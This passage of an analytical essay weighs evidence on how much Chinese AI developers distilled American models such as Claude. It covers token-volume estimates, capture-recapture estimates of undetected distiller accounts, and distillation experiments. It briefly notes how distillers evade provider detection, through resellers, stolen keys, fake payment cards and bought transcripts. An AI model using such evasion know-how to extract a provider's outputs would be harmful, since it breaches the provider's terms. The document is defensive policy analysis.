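Under the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. According to *State of AI*, OpenRouter handled 0.92 trillion tokens in a year for all its traffic to Moonshot's open models. Lambert says his institute fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens, and he thought ten times as much would be very reasonable. Even 200 billion tokens would be only 5% to 13% of Alibaba's estimated total. Alibaba may have discarded most of the material, but more likely much of the total consists of requests, many of which repeat earlier text.

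The NSA, CISA and FBI write of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests". Taken literally, this means about a thousand tokens per exchange, a tenth of Lambert's lower figure. The agencies may have counted only responses, for which a thousand tokens is plausible. More likely they didn't intend a ratio, and their wording is vague enough to fit Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax too. His assumption is harder to reconcile with their wording for Alibaba, since an agency that knew of trillions of tokens would hardly have written "billions".

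Anthropic could easily settle this by publishing the token counts for requests and responses, but it has published neither. It should have both numbers for every exchange it counted, because it charges API customers by the token, at different rates for requests and responses.

### The comparison with DeepSeek-R1

CNAS compared Lambert's estimate with R1's fine-tuning set of 6.4 billion tokens. It split the estimate equally among three companies, which gave DeepSeek 50 to 133 billion tokens. Splitting it by the exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company gives very different results.

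| Company and count | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning set | Multiple at 400 tokens per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Moonshot, February | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 | 0.2 |
| MiniMax, February | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 121 to 303 billion | 19 to 47 | 0.8 |
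| Moonshot, May to July | 230 to 575 billion | 36 to 90 | 1.4 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | 236 to 590 | 9 |

When CNAS published its paper in June, none of the three companies had exceeded R1's set by "orders of magnitude", even under Lambert's assumption, and DeepSeek's total was smaller than R1's set. By September, "orders of magnitude" would have been accurate for Alibaba, and DeepSeek's two weeks in July would have put it well above R1's set. These comparisons depend on the assumed number of tokens per exchange. At 400 tokens, only Alibaba's and Moonshot's summer totals are larger than R1's set.

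The length of a useful response probably lies between these figures. DeepSeek's paper on R1 reports about 800,000 examples for this stage of training, so Epoch AI's estimate implies about 8,000 tokens per example. A company that collected full reasoning traces could therefore have obtained thousands of tokens from a single exchange, while one that asked Claude to grade answers might have obtained a few dozen.

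The R1 figure also counts only examples that DeepSeek had selected and cleaned, whereas the exchange counts cover raw traffic. R1 came out in January 2025, so the exchanges DeepSeek made in July 2026 can't have helped to train it, and it is used here only for a comparison of scale.

### How much reached a training set

The best public clue to how much developers keep comes from Zhipu. Anthropic attributed 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to the company, and at most about a quarter of them could have carried a reasoning trace through Zhipu's extraction system.

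At Lambert's length of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 3 million exchanges contain 30 to 75 billion tokens, and the quarter that might have carried traces contains 8 to 19 billion. Zhipu would then have discarded some of those. If it kept just under half, as in the TextSeal experiment, 4 to 9 billion tokens would remain, about an eighth of the original estimate. Zhipu could have kept a much larger or smaller share, because it was collecting different material for a different purpose.

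For Moonshot there is even less to go on, because Anthropic doesn't say what share of the 23 million exchanges the company saved.

### What the provider missed

A provider could estimate how many accounts it had missed by comparing two detection methods. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check how many in a second catch are marked.

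Suppose a search for shared payment details finds 3,000 accounts, a classifier that reads prompts finds 2,000, and 1,200 accounts are on both lists. The payment search caught 1,200 of the classifier's 2,000 accounts, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all the accounts, there must be 3,000 / 0.6 = 5,000. The general formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each method found and m is the number they have in common. Between them the methods found 3,000 + 2,000 − 1,200 = 3,800 different accounts, so the provider missed 1,200. (It is a coincidence that this equals the overlap.)

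Chance alone would put this estimate off by only about 140 accounts either way, at 95% confidence. The error could be much larger if both methods catch the same careless accounts. Suppose there are 12,500 accounts, 2,500 careless and 10,000 careful. The payment search catches 80% of the careless accounts and 10% of the careful ones, and the classifier catches 60% and 5%, respectively.

- The payment search finds 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000.
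- The classifier finds 1,500 + 500 = 2,000.
- Both find 1,200 + 50 = 1,250.
- The formula gives 3,000 × 2,000 / 1,250 = 4,800.

The provider would conclude that it had missed about 1,050 accounts, when it had missed 8,750. Real detection methods probably overlap in this way, since a distiller that reuses payment cards is likely to also be careless about repetitive prompts. Investigators also use one clue to search for others, which puts the same accounts on both lists.

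Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If 500 of the payment search's 3,000 accounts were innocent and the classifier flagged none of them, the correct calculation would be 2,500 × 2,000 / 1,200, or about 4,170. Two methods designed to find different kinds of account, such as accounts accessed with stolen keys and new accounts with fake cards, might have almost no overlap, and the formula would then give a total that is far too large.

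The public lists of accused companies offer a simple test of the method. Anthropic has named seven companies and the NSA, CISA and FBI have named six, with five in common. The formula gives 7 × 6 / 5 = 8.4 companies, and the two lists already contain eight. If the lists were independent, this would suggest that hardly any distillers had escaped notice. But the government and the providers share intelligence, and a company that hid its identity well could easily be missing from both lists.

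Even a good estimate of the number of missed accounts wouldn't show how many exchanges they made. If the 3,800 detected accounts each sent 850 exchanges a day, as Alibaba's did at the campaign's peak, and the 1,200 missed accounts each sent six, like those in one of Moonshot's networks, the missed accounts would add only 0.2% to the traffic. If the missed accounts were stolen business accounts with high usage limits, they could add more traffic than all the detected accounts.

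A provider could test its detection more directly by running mock campaigns. A separate team would buy access from resellers, send realistic distillation requests and record how many the investigators caught. This would measure the share detected, which is otherwise unknown, but only for distillers about as skilful as the team. No provider appears to have published such a test.

### Companies nobody has named

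A company may be distilling even if no provider has accused it. Xu (2026), in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, treated the lack of public accusations as evidence on 16 June, after visiting most of the leading Chinese developers. He argued that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they are short of good data, while developers inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. He accepted that the large companies might be distilling too, but wrote that Anthropic hadn't caught them, "or they would have been called out publicly already".

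Anthropic had already accused Alibaba, one of Xu's examples of a company with plenty of its own data, in a letter dated 10 June, six days before Xu's article. Reuters made the accusation public on 24 June, eight days after the article. It was Anthropic's first accusation against a major Chinese technology conglomerate, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Xiaomi, another of Xu's examples, ran its campaign in March and April by Anthropic's account, but Anthropic didn't disclose it until September.

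Xu may still be right that large companies depend less on distillation, because Alibaba's enormous count measures how much it used Claude, which doesn't establish how much it needed to. He was wrong, though, to assume that Anthropic would publish whatever it found without much delay. Providers may also withhold names, as Google did in February.

The lack of an accusation is still only weak evidence that a company isn't distilling. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is distilling, and a 40% chance that a provider would have caught and named it by now if it were. Hearing no accusation should lower the observer's estimate from 50% to about 38%. Xu's other two examples of developers inside large companies were at ByteDance and Tencent, which neither Anthropic nor the three agencies have accused. That should make an observer only slightly more inclined to believe that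 they don't distil American models.

### Other providers and bought transcripts

Anthropic's counts do not cover GPT, Gemini or Grok. Lambert notes that it is hard to know how much the accused companies used other American models, and the available evidence provides almost no basis for estimating a total from Anthropic's counts.

Two estimates of how much other companies' models would add to Anthropic's count for Moonshot differ widely, and neither is credible. Claude models account for about a third of the models that the NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot distilled. If Moonshot had used them all equally, the others would add about 200% to Anthropic's count, but the list doesn't show how often Moonshot used each one. OpenAI counted an average of 8,000 prompts a day in July, which would add about 3% to Anthropic's daily average of 250,000, but it counted only one extraction pattern over two days.

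There is no count of purchased transcripts from which to estimate a total. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls buying other people's conversations "an elusive vector", whereas providers may be able to stop direct requests. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, writes that transfer stations keep their prices low partly by selling customers' logs to Chinese model makers. But Uren draws on research by Qian, who considered the systematic sale of logs unverified, so Uren's article isn't separate evidence.

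Even complete sales records would leave open whether to count exchanges or copies sold, because a vendor can sell the same transcript repeatedly. If five developers each bought the same million transcripts, Claude would have answered a million requests, but the answers could appear in five training sets. Anthropic's published counts might already include some of those requests, if it had attributed the vendor's accounts to a distiller. Adding purchases to detected exchanges would then count those requests twice.

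### What a partial count can support

Several people who have written about the published figures acknowledge that they cover little. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) says the disclosures "do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector", since Anthropic's numbers concern only campaigns against Claude. Lambert, who produced the token estimate, calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact". CNAS, which relies on his estimate, accepts that the evidence is scattered across American companies and unavailable to analysts.

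Two defensible totals for Alibaba can be far apart once the uncertain steps are combined. The values below are illustrative, and none is extreme.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges detected | 151 million | 151 million |
| Tokens per exchange | 400 | 25,000 |
| Share kept | 10% | 50% |
| Share of exchanges detected | 100% | 50% |
| Tokens used in training | 6 billion | 3.8 trillion |

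The high total is more than 600 times the low one, before adding other providers or bought transcripts. Most of the gap comes from the assumed length of an exchange. If Anthropic published the number of tokens, the two totals would differ only tenfold under the remaining assumptions.

Dollar estimates are no better supported. The Next Web reports that US officials have put the cost of unauthorised distillation to American developers at billions of dollars, but doesn't explain how they reached that figure. Any such figure depends on estimates of how much the distillers took and how many sales the developers lost as a result.

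CNAS replies that policymakers can't wait for complete information. It points out that the disclosed figures include only the campaigns that providers detected and chose to report, and concludes that the real volume is "likely far larger". SCSP also treats the companies' totals as lower bounds.

A lower bound is enough for some decisions. If Anthropic's attribution is right, 151 million exchanges are too many to have come from a few curious Alibaba engineers trying out Claude. A provider deciding whether to spend more on identity checks doesn't need to know whether the true number is 200 million or 500 million. CNAS is probably right that the true total is higher than the detected one, given how many campaigns came to light after its paper appeared, but "far larger" is a judgement it doesn't support with a calculation.

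A minimum of 151 million exchanges does not establish a minimum of 1.5 trillion tokens of training data, because the conversion relies on a guessed length per exchange and Alibaba may have kept only a fraction of the text. CNAS makes this mistake with Google's figure. It converts the 100,000 prompts in one campaign into 1 to 2.5 billion tokens and adds them to its estimate of what distillers extracted, although Google said it had protected the reasoning those prompts were meant to extract.

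Anthropic could publish a lower bound in a more useful unit, the number of tokens of Claude's written-out reasoning that Alibaba collected. It says that Alibaba saved this reasoning and converted it into fine-tuning data. The count would leave out requests, failed attempts and repeated text. If Anthropic could also match some of the passages to Alibaba's training files, the tokens in those passages would give a minimum for how much of Claude's reasoning Alibaba prepared for training.

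## How much distillation improves a model

Even an exact count of the tokens that Alibaba put into its training files would not show how much better Qwen became. The direct test is the one CNAS describes, training the same model with and without the distilled data:

gain = score with distilled data − score without it

To measure how much distillation improves a model, a researcher would have to train the model with and without it, keep everything else identical, and repeat each run, because two runs of the same recipe rarely end with the same score.

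Outsiders can't measure the improvement themselves, because the developer holds the model and its own data, and the distilled data is scattered across the American companies that served the requests. CNAS cites a projection that full-scale training runs, which already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Any result might also go out of date quickly. CNAS expects a teacher model that grades solutions 10,000 tokens long to affect a student quite differently from one that grades solutions 10 million tokens long.

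The gain also depends on what the second run gets in place of the distilled data. Suppose a model scores 70 with Claude's answers, 55 with nothing in their place, 66 with answers from a freely downloadable model, and 68 if the developer spends the money on more RL instead. The gain from distilling Claude is then 15, 4 or 2 points. The 15-point gain measures how much the data improved the model, while the smaller gains are closer to what the developer would lose if Anthropic managed to block its access to Claude.

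A provider could run a smaller version of the experiment. Anthropic, for example, could fine-tune a published model on the exchanges it attributed to each company. In September it reported that, in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It also found that distilling a frontier model can help a student reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. But Anthropic did not name the student model or give scores or the number of exchanges, and it does not appear to have published the research. "Fewer" is also hard to interpret, because the largest campaign in the same report had nearly 400 times as many exchanges as the smallest.

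### From copying style to copying reasoning

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) gave researchers good reason at the time to doubt that a student model learned much from a chatbot's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on text from ChatGPT, and these students mostly picked up its confident style. Human raters often liked the students' answers as much as ChatGPT's, but the students improved little on tasks that the training text didn't cover well.

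Training data sets have become much larger since then, and their examples much longer. According to RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Stanford's Alpaca, from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or fewer than 200 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt. Much of the extra length is the teacher's reasoning, which the student now trains on along with the answer.

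Style is hard to separate from ability, because a stylistic habit such as checking an answer also catches mistakes. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) compares distilled models with base models and with models trained by RL alone. The distilled models used many more logical connectives, and they more often tried a problem from several angles and monitored their own understanding. The paper credits these habits for the models' more flexible reasoning.

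### Experiments with known teachers

*The Distillation Game* (2026) provides the most direct test on American commercial models. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on step-by-step solutions from three commercial models. They also trained a comparison model on questions and answers alone. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

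| Training text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The gain on GSM8K is very large, but the starting score of 0.76% is misleadingly low. Meta reports about 78% on GSM8K for its own instruction-tuned version of this model, well above any of the distilled models, so much of what they learned was probably how to set out a solution and finish it. On MATH, training on Gemini's solutions added less than one point over training on bare answers, and training on Claude's added five. The researchers found that summaries of a teacher's reasoning helped, though less than full traces, so a provider that shows customers only summaries reduces the benefit of distillation but does not eliminate it.

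When DeepSeek released R1, it ran a larger experiment, fine-tuning several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had used for R1 itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the results on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
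| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A note in the Epoch AI essay describes this as distillation with access to R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on written examples, which is closer to what an API customer could do.

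In the same paper, DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL and no teacher. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH and 55.0% on GPQA. By that comparison, training on R1's examples added about 26 points on AIME, 7 on GPQA and 3 on MATH, where the student had little room left to improve. A single figure for the gain from distillation would hide most of this variation.

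Epoch AI estimates that, without a teacher, a developer would need several times as much pre-training compute to match the distilled students on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. The evidence on broader ability is rougher. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI has full access to its own teacher models. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the compute a company needs several-fold, which would not close the roughly tenfold compute gap between many Chinese developers and the richest American ones.

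Most of these tests concern mathematics, whereas the accused companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming and long tasks with tools. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes closer to that. Researchers let a small student consult an adviser model while it practised such tasks. They used only the adviser's text, which is all an API customer gets, and then tested the student with no adviser available. Its average success rate depended on how it had learned:

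- 52.1% when it learned only from its own unaided successes.
- 55.4% when it imitated the responses it had produced after consulting the adviser.
- 59.8% when it used the consultations to score its own attempts.

Imitation, the method closest to the accused companies' alleged SFT, therefore raised scores by about 3 points compared with using no adviser, and the better method raised them by almost 8. Two students trained with the full method also improved on other tests, gaining between 4.4 and 9.9 points on the programming benchmarks Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro.

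All of these students are small, and most started far below their teachers. Kimi K3 and the latest Qwen models are much closer to Claude, so they have less to gain on most tasks, although the few points they could gain from distillation may be harder to get by other means. No comparable experiment on a model of that size appears to be public.

### Why more exchanges can bring smaller gains

A small set of well-chosen questions can improve a model almost as much as a far larger set. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning from Google's Gemini. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME before this training, 15 after training on 1,000 carefully chosen questions, and 16 after training on all 59,000 questions the researchers had collected. With 1,000 questions picked at random, it solved 11. Thirty problems is a small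 test, but the extra 58,000 questions added far less than the chosen 1,000.

Lambert thinks that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building an SFT data set. He gives CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead, as an example of a new field where distillation could help. A few thousand good solutions there might improve a Chinese model more than millions of programming answers would, but they would add little to a provider's total.

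The strongest teacher is also not always the best one. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student with 9 billion parameters raised its average score on programming problems from 7.10 to 13.55 after learning from a copy of itself that had been improved with RL. Training with either of two teachers less similar to the student, one of them with 27 billion parameters, reduced the number of problems on which it earned credit from 70 to between 47 and 54. These teachers scored every token the student wrote, and Claude's customers can't get such scores from Claude. But Lambert says that in ordinary SFT, too, the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, surprising model often works best.

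Training on a better model's answers can damage unrelated abilities. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* reports that students trained on other models' replies to ordinary chat requests mostly kept their scores on instruction following and multiple-choice questions, but some became much worse at mathematics. This happened to Qwen models even when the teacher was Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The researchers tentatively conclude that the student adopts an unfamiliar way of reasoning and uses it badly. A little more training on the student's own earlier answers usually restored its scores quickly. A competent developer would probably notice and fix the problem, so this is better evidence that distillation takes skill than that it causes lasting harm.

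The measured effect can also depend on when training stops. In one experiment from *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a student model initially solved 40% of a set of olympiad problems. Its accuracy dropped to between 15% and 25% within ten training steps, returned to 40% only after 30 to 55 steps, and then kept rising. The student had copied the teacher's long, self-correcting reasoning before it could reason that way reliably. A researcher who stopped at the tenth step would have concluded that distilling from this teacher made the student worse.

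Later returns may also shrink because a student fails less often on familiar problems as it improves, which leaves it less to learn from the teacher on those problems. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* reports that a teacher's guidance is much closer to ideal on a student's failed attempts than on its successful ones, where it tends to turn into noise. A developer can find harder problems, but then the choice of problems limits progress more than the number of exchanges does.

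### What reinforcement learning leaves for the teacher

RL can reward a solution only after the student has produced one. If the student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt, p, is 0.01%, its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is about 0.6%, so almost all the compute goes to failed attempts. If SFT on a teacher's solutions raises p to 5%, that chance rises to 96%, and RL has successes to reinforce. A fairly small distilled data set could therefore have a large effect on the finished model. This mechanism is also the best technical argument for what CNAS calls a "flywheel", in which skills gained through RL feed into the training of the next base model and each round starts from a higher level.

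But a developer has other ways to raise p. It can start with easier problems, or save the student's rare successes and train on those. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, by RL alone, without a teacher's reasoning. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, compared with 79.8% for R1, but its reasoning was often hard to read.

A much newer example is MAI-Thinking-1, a trillion-parameter model that Microsoft AI (2026) says it trained "without distillation from third-party models". The model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro. According to Interconnects, Microsoft first trained three specialist models with RL, then fine-tuned one model on their reasoning, in effect using its own models as teachers, and finished with more RL.

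MAI-Thinking-1 is good evidence that a company can build a strong reasoning model without distilling a rival's. But Microsoft did not train a second version with distilled data, so nobody knows how much time or money distillation would have saved. Microsoft is also far richer than Moonshot or Zhipu, so its success may not show that they could do the same. And the web contains so many chatbot answers that it is hard to guarantee any recent model was trained without them.

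Chinese developers' published recipes also rely heavily on RL. Interconnects lists one SFT stage for Zhipu's GLM-5, followed by separate RL stages for reasoning, agentic work and general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was trained with SFT, then with RL on both text and images. These lists do not show how much each stage contributed or who wrote the SFT answers. Lambert argues that distillation matters less than it used to because RL now accounts for a larger share of a model's final performance, and he expects this trend to continue. He also doubts that a top American model would help much as a grader during RL, because graders are unreliable and using Fable at that scale would cost too much.

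Newer methods complicate his forecast because they let a teacher correct the student's own attempts. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that RL gives the student one number for a whole attempt, while a teacher can give feedback on every token. In Alibaba's tests, a Qwen3 model trained this way scored 74.4% on AIME, versus 55.0% from imitating the teacher's answers, and the training used about a tenth as much computing power as RL. This approach normally needs the teacher's probabilities, so Alibaba can use it with its own models but not with Claude. The experiment with the adviser suggests that text alone can provide part of the benefit. If that works for very large models, access to Claude could become more valuable to distillers again, even with RL as the main stage of training.

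### Reading the gap between American and Chinese models

Outsiders can't run the experiment, so many people look at how far Chinese models trail American ones. SCSP does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. It estimates from the chart that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

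If distillation drove this convergence, the gap should have narrowed fastest when distillation was heaviest. The NSA, CISA and FBI trace the campaigns back to at least late 2024. Most of the narrowing had happened by then, and the gap grew during 2025. This is only weak evidence against distillation as the main cause, because companies may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have grown more in 2025 if they had stopped. SCSP warns that convergence doesn't establish causation and that benchmarks can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

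The length of the delay is no more conclusive. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Distillation would produce roughly this kind of delay, because a developer has to wait for the teacher's release, collect its answers and then train on them. But independent teams can also follow quickly once they know something is possible. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came fairly close to matching it within seven months, using limited public information. Its model scored about 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. Epoch AI itself attributes the steady gap between American and Chinese models to a difference in computing power that hasn't changed much either.

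Others look at which skills Chinese models have. CNAS observes that they come close to American models on tests such as SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real programming problems, but lag on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this if programming skill is easier to copy. But a company with limited computing power might also sensibly choose to work on skills that customers pay for, which could produce the same pattern. CNAS concedes that outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart, and the concession is somewhat more credible because CNAS argues strongly that distillation is a threat.

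The scores may also overstate how good Chinese models are for reasons unrelated to distillation. Lambert wrote for Interconnects in February that Chinese developers approach benchmarks differently, which makes their models look a bit closer to American ones than they are. Scores can overstate the ability of distilled models too. Epoch AI notes that a developer may tune them for particular tests, and that OpenAI's mini models often do worse when a task requires a lot of factual knowledge.

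A sudden loss of access would be more informative than any of these comparisons. If the drop in extraction that Anthropic reported in October is real, and the accused companies can't easily replace Claude's reasoning, their next models should fall further behind, especially on the tasks they used Claude for. The companies could reduce the effect by using saved answers or switching to another provider, so a small change would be hard to interpret. A large change limited to those tasks would be fairly strong evidence that distillation had improved their models.

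### What it means to "depend" on distillation

Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks distillation is useless. The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim, that it is the "core" of the accused companies' strategy. The scale of the campaigns is reasonable evidence of what the companies planned and hoped for, but a company can build its strategy around distillation and still gain less from it than from its own reinforcement learning.

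CNAS makes a different claim, that distillation gives Chinese developers larger and faster gains than they could achieve alone. It argues that some of the benefits extend beyond any single model. American servers generate the data, which frees scarce Chinese chips for other work, and once a developer has published a model trained on Claude's answers, other Chinese developers can distil that model freely. If so, even a perfect experiment comparing one company's model trained with and without Claude's answers would understate the benefit to China as a whole, because the version trained without them could still learn from a rival's model that had used them.

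The second argument is also less alarming in one respect, because good open models give every developer another model to distil from, so each loses less if Anthropic cuts off its access. Lambert makes this point, and adds that open models may be easier to distil because developers can modify them. Chinese companies could also pay human experts for training material, as American developers do. That would be slower and more expensive, so distillation would save them a lot, but they could eventually do without it.

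Toner told the Senate that distillation "clearly provides a boost" but that several other factors are at least as important, including Chinese researchers' own innovations and other forms of theft, such as hacking. She also said that public information does not show how significant the boost is. Her position is compatible with much of what CNAS says, because a factor can matter strategically without being the largest one. It is harder to reconcile with the agencies' use of the word "core". Lambert goes further, and wrote in February that he would not call distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese developers achieve after pre-training. He works on open models, so he knows firsthand how much remains to be done after SFT, but he also has a stake in keeping distillation respectable.

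These people are partly answering different questions:

| What "depend" could mean | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Today's models would be worse without distillation | The same model trained with and without the data |
| Progress would slow for long if access ended | Results after a real cut-off, including any substitutes |
| Distillation contributes more than any other factor | Comparable estimates for chips, staff and research |
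| Companies plan their development around it | Budgets and internal documents |

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, add another meaning. They want American companies to be able to slow down for safety's sake, so they ask what the gap would look like if that happened. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips and espionage as well as distillation. If Chinese developers relied mainly on American teachers, their progress should slow when the teachers stopped improving. But a student doesn't have to stop at its teacher's level. Lambert recalls a time when Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

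Some of the disagreement is therefore about facts that experiments could settle. Lambert and CNAS have different expectations about how much of a teacher's help remains after extensive RL, and about how well an open model could replace Claude. The rest of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had the results, because people are asking different questions. Suppose that, without Claude, a Chinese company would have released the same model four months later. That delay could matter a great deal to an official worried about which country first has a model capable of serious cyberattacks, while someone asking whether Chinese companies can build such models at all would take it to suggest that they can.
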